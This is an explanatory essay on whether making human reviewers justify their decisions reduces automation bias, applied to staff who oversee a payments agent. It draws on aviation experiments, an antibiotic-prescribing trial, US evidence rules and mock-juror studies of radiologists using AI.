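In psychology, accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to somebody else. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it as a remedy for automation bias, in work with NASA. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, from commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. A payments reviewer makes an omission error by letting a fraudulent payment through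 on the live feed because the monitor didn't flag it. Approving whatever the agent has prepared is closer to a commission error.

In one experiment, students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was usually right. Some expected to have to justify their performance afterwards. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, but having to answer for response speed did not bring the same benefit. Similarly, a manager who asks reviewers only about the length of the queue probably won't get more careful reviews.

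The results for professional pilots were weaker. Telling pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference, but those who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also focuses on whether people felt accountable. Researchers cannot assign that feeling at random, so perhaps careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

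In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but holding students accountable removed the difference. Both aids were far less reliable than the payments agent, so these students had much more reason to be suspicious.

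Accountability can also make people defensive. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and has not revealed its own views. People tend to say what they know the audience wants to hear, and once they have committed to a decision, they tend to look for reasons it was right. The company should therefore show the comment box before the reviewer clicks "approve" rather than after, and send the reasons to someone other than the manager who wants the queue cleared.

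Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish process accountability, which concerns how a person reached a decision, from outcome accountability, which concerns how the decision turned out. A written reason is a form of process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability, but also identifies blind spots in that research. In a later ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters who answered for both were also more accurate than those who answered for their methods alone.

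Unlike forecasters, payments reviewers often don't learn whether they were right. At a fault rate of 0.1%, a year's 2,600 flagged payments would include two or three faulty ones. Even a reviewer who catches 80% of faults would have about a 41% chance of missing at least one that year. If the company judged reviewers only by real losses, it would often blame careful people for bad luck. Planted errors provide more outcomes to judge, so the company could use them alongside written reasons.

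### Doctors who had to justify an antibiotic

The best evidence from ordinary work comes from a trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. It studied how 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles prescribed antibiotics for illnesses for which they are inappropriate, such as flu and acute bronchitis. Every clinician received training on the prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three of the following interventions for 18 months.

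Under "accountable justification", a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses had to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would show "no justification given". Under "suggested alternatives", the software displayed other treatments. Under "peer comparison", clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

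| Group | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | A year after the interventions ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 6.3% |

Much of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, since the rate also fell by 11 percentage points in practices with no intervention. After adjusting for this and for earlier trends, the researchers estimated that accountable justification lowered the rate by a further 7.0 points and peer comparison by 5.2. The estimate for suggested alternatives was 5.0 points, but that could have been chance.

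The effect of accountable justification faded when the prompts stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports the follow-up study's estimates that the rate in that group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% within a year and was no longer significantly below the control group's. Peer comparison had a more lasting effect. The researchers suggest that clinicians soon notice when a prompt disappears, while the comparisons may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. The payments company therefore shouldn't expect requiring reasons for three months to create a lasting habit. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports the researchers' view that clinics might reasonably keep such interventions permanently.

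In an earlier pilot of the same three interventions, clearly inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reported no significant link between the fall and any of the interventions. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials involving children, found that interventions with accountability and feedback had relatively consistent effects.

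All this evidence concerns reasons for acting, and it may not carry over to doing nothing. Approving a flagged payment at least takes a click, so the company could attach a prompt to it, as the researchers did with prescriptions. The prompt might then reduce approvals. A reduction in prescriptions was an improvement in the trial because the researchers counted only visits in which an antibiotic was inappropriate. Most flagged payments, however, are fine. Suppose the prompt led the reviewer to reject an extra 7% of the 200 payments, or 14. At a fault rate of 1%, only about two of the 200 would be faulty, so about 12 or more of the extra rejections would delay a supplier's money unnecessarily.

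The trial also doesn't show whether clinicians thought harder or just wanted to avoid typing a justification. The reason matters little to a patient who is spared an unnecessary antibiotic, but a reviewer who rejects payments just to avoid typing is no more attentive than before.

The reviewer doesn't click anything for the 3,800 unflagged payments, so the company has no action to attach a prompt to. It could interrupt the reviewer every few minutes to ask why they haven't pressed the stop button, but they would probably learn to dismiss the question.

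### When only one choice needs a reason

A reason takes time to write, so requiring it for only one choice makes the other more attractive. Suppose a fraudulent payment would cost the company €18,400 and delaying a good one would cost it €50. If p is the chance of fraud, the company should be indifferent between approving and rejecting when:

p × 18,400 = (1 − p) × 50

This gives a p of about 0.27%, and the reviewer should reject anything riskier. But the reviewer doesn't personally pay for either mistake. Suppose the mistakes matter to them only a hundredth as much as to the company, as if they cost €184 and €0.50, while two minutes of writing feels like a full €1.

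| When the reviewer must write a reason | Payments the reviewer rejects |
|---|---|
| Never, or for both choices | Those with more than a 0.27% chance of fraud |
| Only when approving | All of them |
| Only when rejecting | Those with more than a 0.81% chance of fraud |

The figures are invented, and a manager would soon question a real reviewer who rejected everything, but the direction of the effect is realistic. Reviewers may favor whichever decision needs no reason, stopping good payments if only approvals need one and letting doubtful payments through if only rejections do. Bank analysts now face a mild version of the second imbalance. Under US guidance from October 2025, they are not expected to give a reason for not reporting a transaction, but a report still needs a narrative.

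A company might deliberately make approval more work because reviewers already have reasons not to intervene. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. A reviewer who stops a good payment may also get an angry call from the supplier, while one who approves a bad payment may never find out. The extra work could offset these pressures, but nobody knows how much to add, and the right amount would probably differ between reviewers.

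Requiring equal effort for both choices is a safer default. The form would have the same fields for approvals and rejections, and the software would preselect neither. One choice may still take more work outside the form. A reviewer should call the supplier before approving a payment to a changed account, but can reject the payment without calling anyone. The company could require the call in both cases and let the reviewer hold the payment if nobody answers.

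The main objection to equal effort is the time it takes. Interventions are rare, so nearly all the extra work comes from explaining inaction. Writing reasons for all 4,000 payments would take a full-time reviewer most of a month. That much work would also encourage reviewers to invent entries, as hospital staff did for ward checks they had skipped.

Equal effort is practical for the 200 flagged payments. On the live feed, the company could let the reviewer pass a payment or press the stop button without giving a reason at the time. The weekly statement and a small random sample would cover the payments that passed, and the reviewer could explain a stop the next day. Requiring a reason before an emergency stop would be dangerous, because a faulty agent sending one payment a second would send another 120 while the reviewer spent two minutes typing.

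### How a record looks after a loss

Suppose one of the 200 approved payments turns out to be fraudulent and the dispute goes to court. Everyone who examines the approval now knows about the fraud and may therefore show hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed in 1995 that knowing the outcome can affect how people judge inaction. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. They told others that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of this group thought the city had been negligent.

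A reason written at the time offers some protection against this bias. If the reviewer wrote "new account confirmed by phone", a judge can consider whether phoning was a sensible check given what the reviewer knew that morning. A detailed record can also hurt the reviewer, for example by showing that they dismissed a red warning after four seconds.

A missing reason can also be evidence. US courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove what it asserts. Records of a regular activity are an exception, and Rule 803(7) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* extends it to missing entries. A party may use a missing entry to prove that something did not happen if the organisation regularly recorded such things. The other side can prevent this by showing that the source of the information or other circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

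The records must satisfy Rule 803(6), which requires that someone with knowledge of the matter made each record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The organisation must also have made such records as a regular practice, and a qualified witness or a certificate must confirm that these conditions are met.

The committee that drafted the rule considered a record's failure to mention something it would ordinarily mention "satisfactory evidence of its nonexistence", according to notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013). UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* gives the example of an employee accused of stealing from a shop. Prosecutors can use the lack of a sales receipt for the item to show that the employee never rang it up.

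The rule's effect on the payments company would depend on what the company regularly records. If it requires a reason for every flagged approval and the disputed one has none, the other side could argue that nobody checked the payment. A missing reason shows very little if the company never records them. A company that introduces the requirement but follows it only most of the time is in an awkward position, because its opponents can point to the gaps in an otherwise regular record. A missing entry for the live feed wouldn't prove that nobody looked at it, because the company doesn't regularly record when people look.

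Parties may still disagree about what they can infer from an omission. Quimbee's *United States v. Muñoz-Franco* describes a bank-fraud case in which the prosecution relied on omissions from the minutes of board and committee meetings. The defendants accepted the minutes as regular business records but argued that the prosecution couldn't use the omissions.

Reasons written for a lawsuit are less useful than those written in the course of work. The committee's notes discuss a 1943 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a train engineer's accident report because the railway had prepared it "for use in litigating, not railroading". A payments reviewer who writes a reason after a supplier complains might face the same objection. But according to the notes, courts have not traditionally excluded a record just because it is self-serving, so the case is not an argument against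 writing ordinary reasons at the time of the decision.

### Jurors and a warning that somebody dismissed

Even when a court admits a record, the jury has to decide what it proves. An experiment with mock jurors gives some idea of how people might judge an overseer who dismissed a correct warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits, in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what it had found and whether jurors learned its error rate. For the brain bleed, the results included these:

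| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed, with no mention of AI | Over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI missed it too, and its negative results are sometimes wrong at a stated rate | About 33% |

The same researchers then tested whether the radiologist's workflow mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% sided with the patient, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and then again with it.

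The monitor's flag on a fraudulent payment would look much like the AI's finding, because both show that software raised a concern and a person dismissed it. Reviewers could protect themselves by rejecting every payment the monitor flags. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes a similar worry that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI. Managers could also be tempted to make the monitor flag fewer payments or to delete its flags as soon as the law allows, and none of these responses would catch more fraud.

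The experiments also suggest a reason to keep fuller records. Jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The payments company could show that its reviewer had done the same only if it had recorded their initial assessment and when they made it. Jurors also took error rates into account, so the company might benefit from knowing how many of the monitor's flags were false alarms. If it keeps the flags but not the reviewer's reasons, a jury would see a warning and an approval but no explanation, which is probably worse for the reviewer than a record of a sensible check.

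The cases were invented, which limits what we can infer from them. According to AJMC (2026), the follow-up study can't predict real outcomes, and a second reading may not help when the AI also misses the problem. The study did not explore why jurors reacted as they did, according to Penn State. A patient with brain damage may also provoke stronger feelings than a company that has lost €18,400. Neither experiment tested whether a written reason would persuade anyone.

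### Who gets the blame

Written reasons could mainly serve to shift blame from the company to the overseer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame when a system they had little control over fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The company chose the agent, the monitor's thresholds and the number of reviewers, but the record of the fraudulent payment names only the reviewer.

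This criticism is fair when a record contains only a name and the word "approved". A fuller record can show that the reviewer had an impossible workload. Suppose 38 flagged payments arrived between 14:00 and 16:00 on the day of the fraud, each with a one-hour deadline. If checking and explaining each payment takes ten minutes, the reviewer had more than six hours of work due by 17:00. The logged times would show that one person could not have done it properly. Tech Policy Press argues that time pressure and productivity targets encourage people to accept a system's output routinely, so uncritical approval is not purely the individual's fault.

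This defence works only if the log records the workload and the reviewer can obtain the log. The company controls the log and may not want a field for "not enough time to check", because repeated entries would show that managers knew about the problem. Reviewers may also avoid the field if they expect a manager to treat its use as an admission of failure. To make the record fairer, software could store the queue length with each decision, and reviewers could have a right to copies of their own entries.

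The company could also require managers to answer reports of overload in writing. A manager who reads such a report and decides against hiring a second reviewer has also decided not to act. That decision affects every payment but comes up only a few times a year, so explaining it would take very little time.
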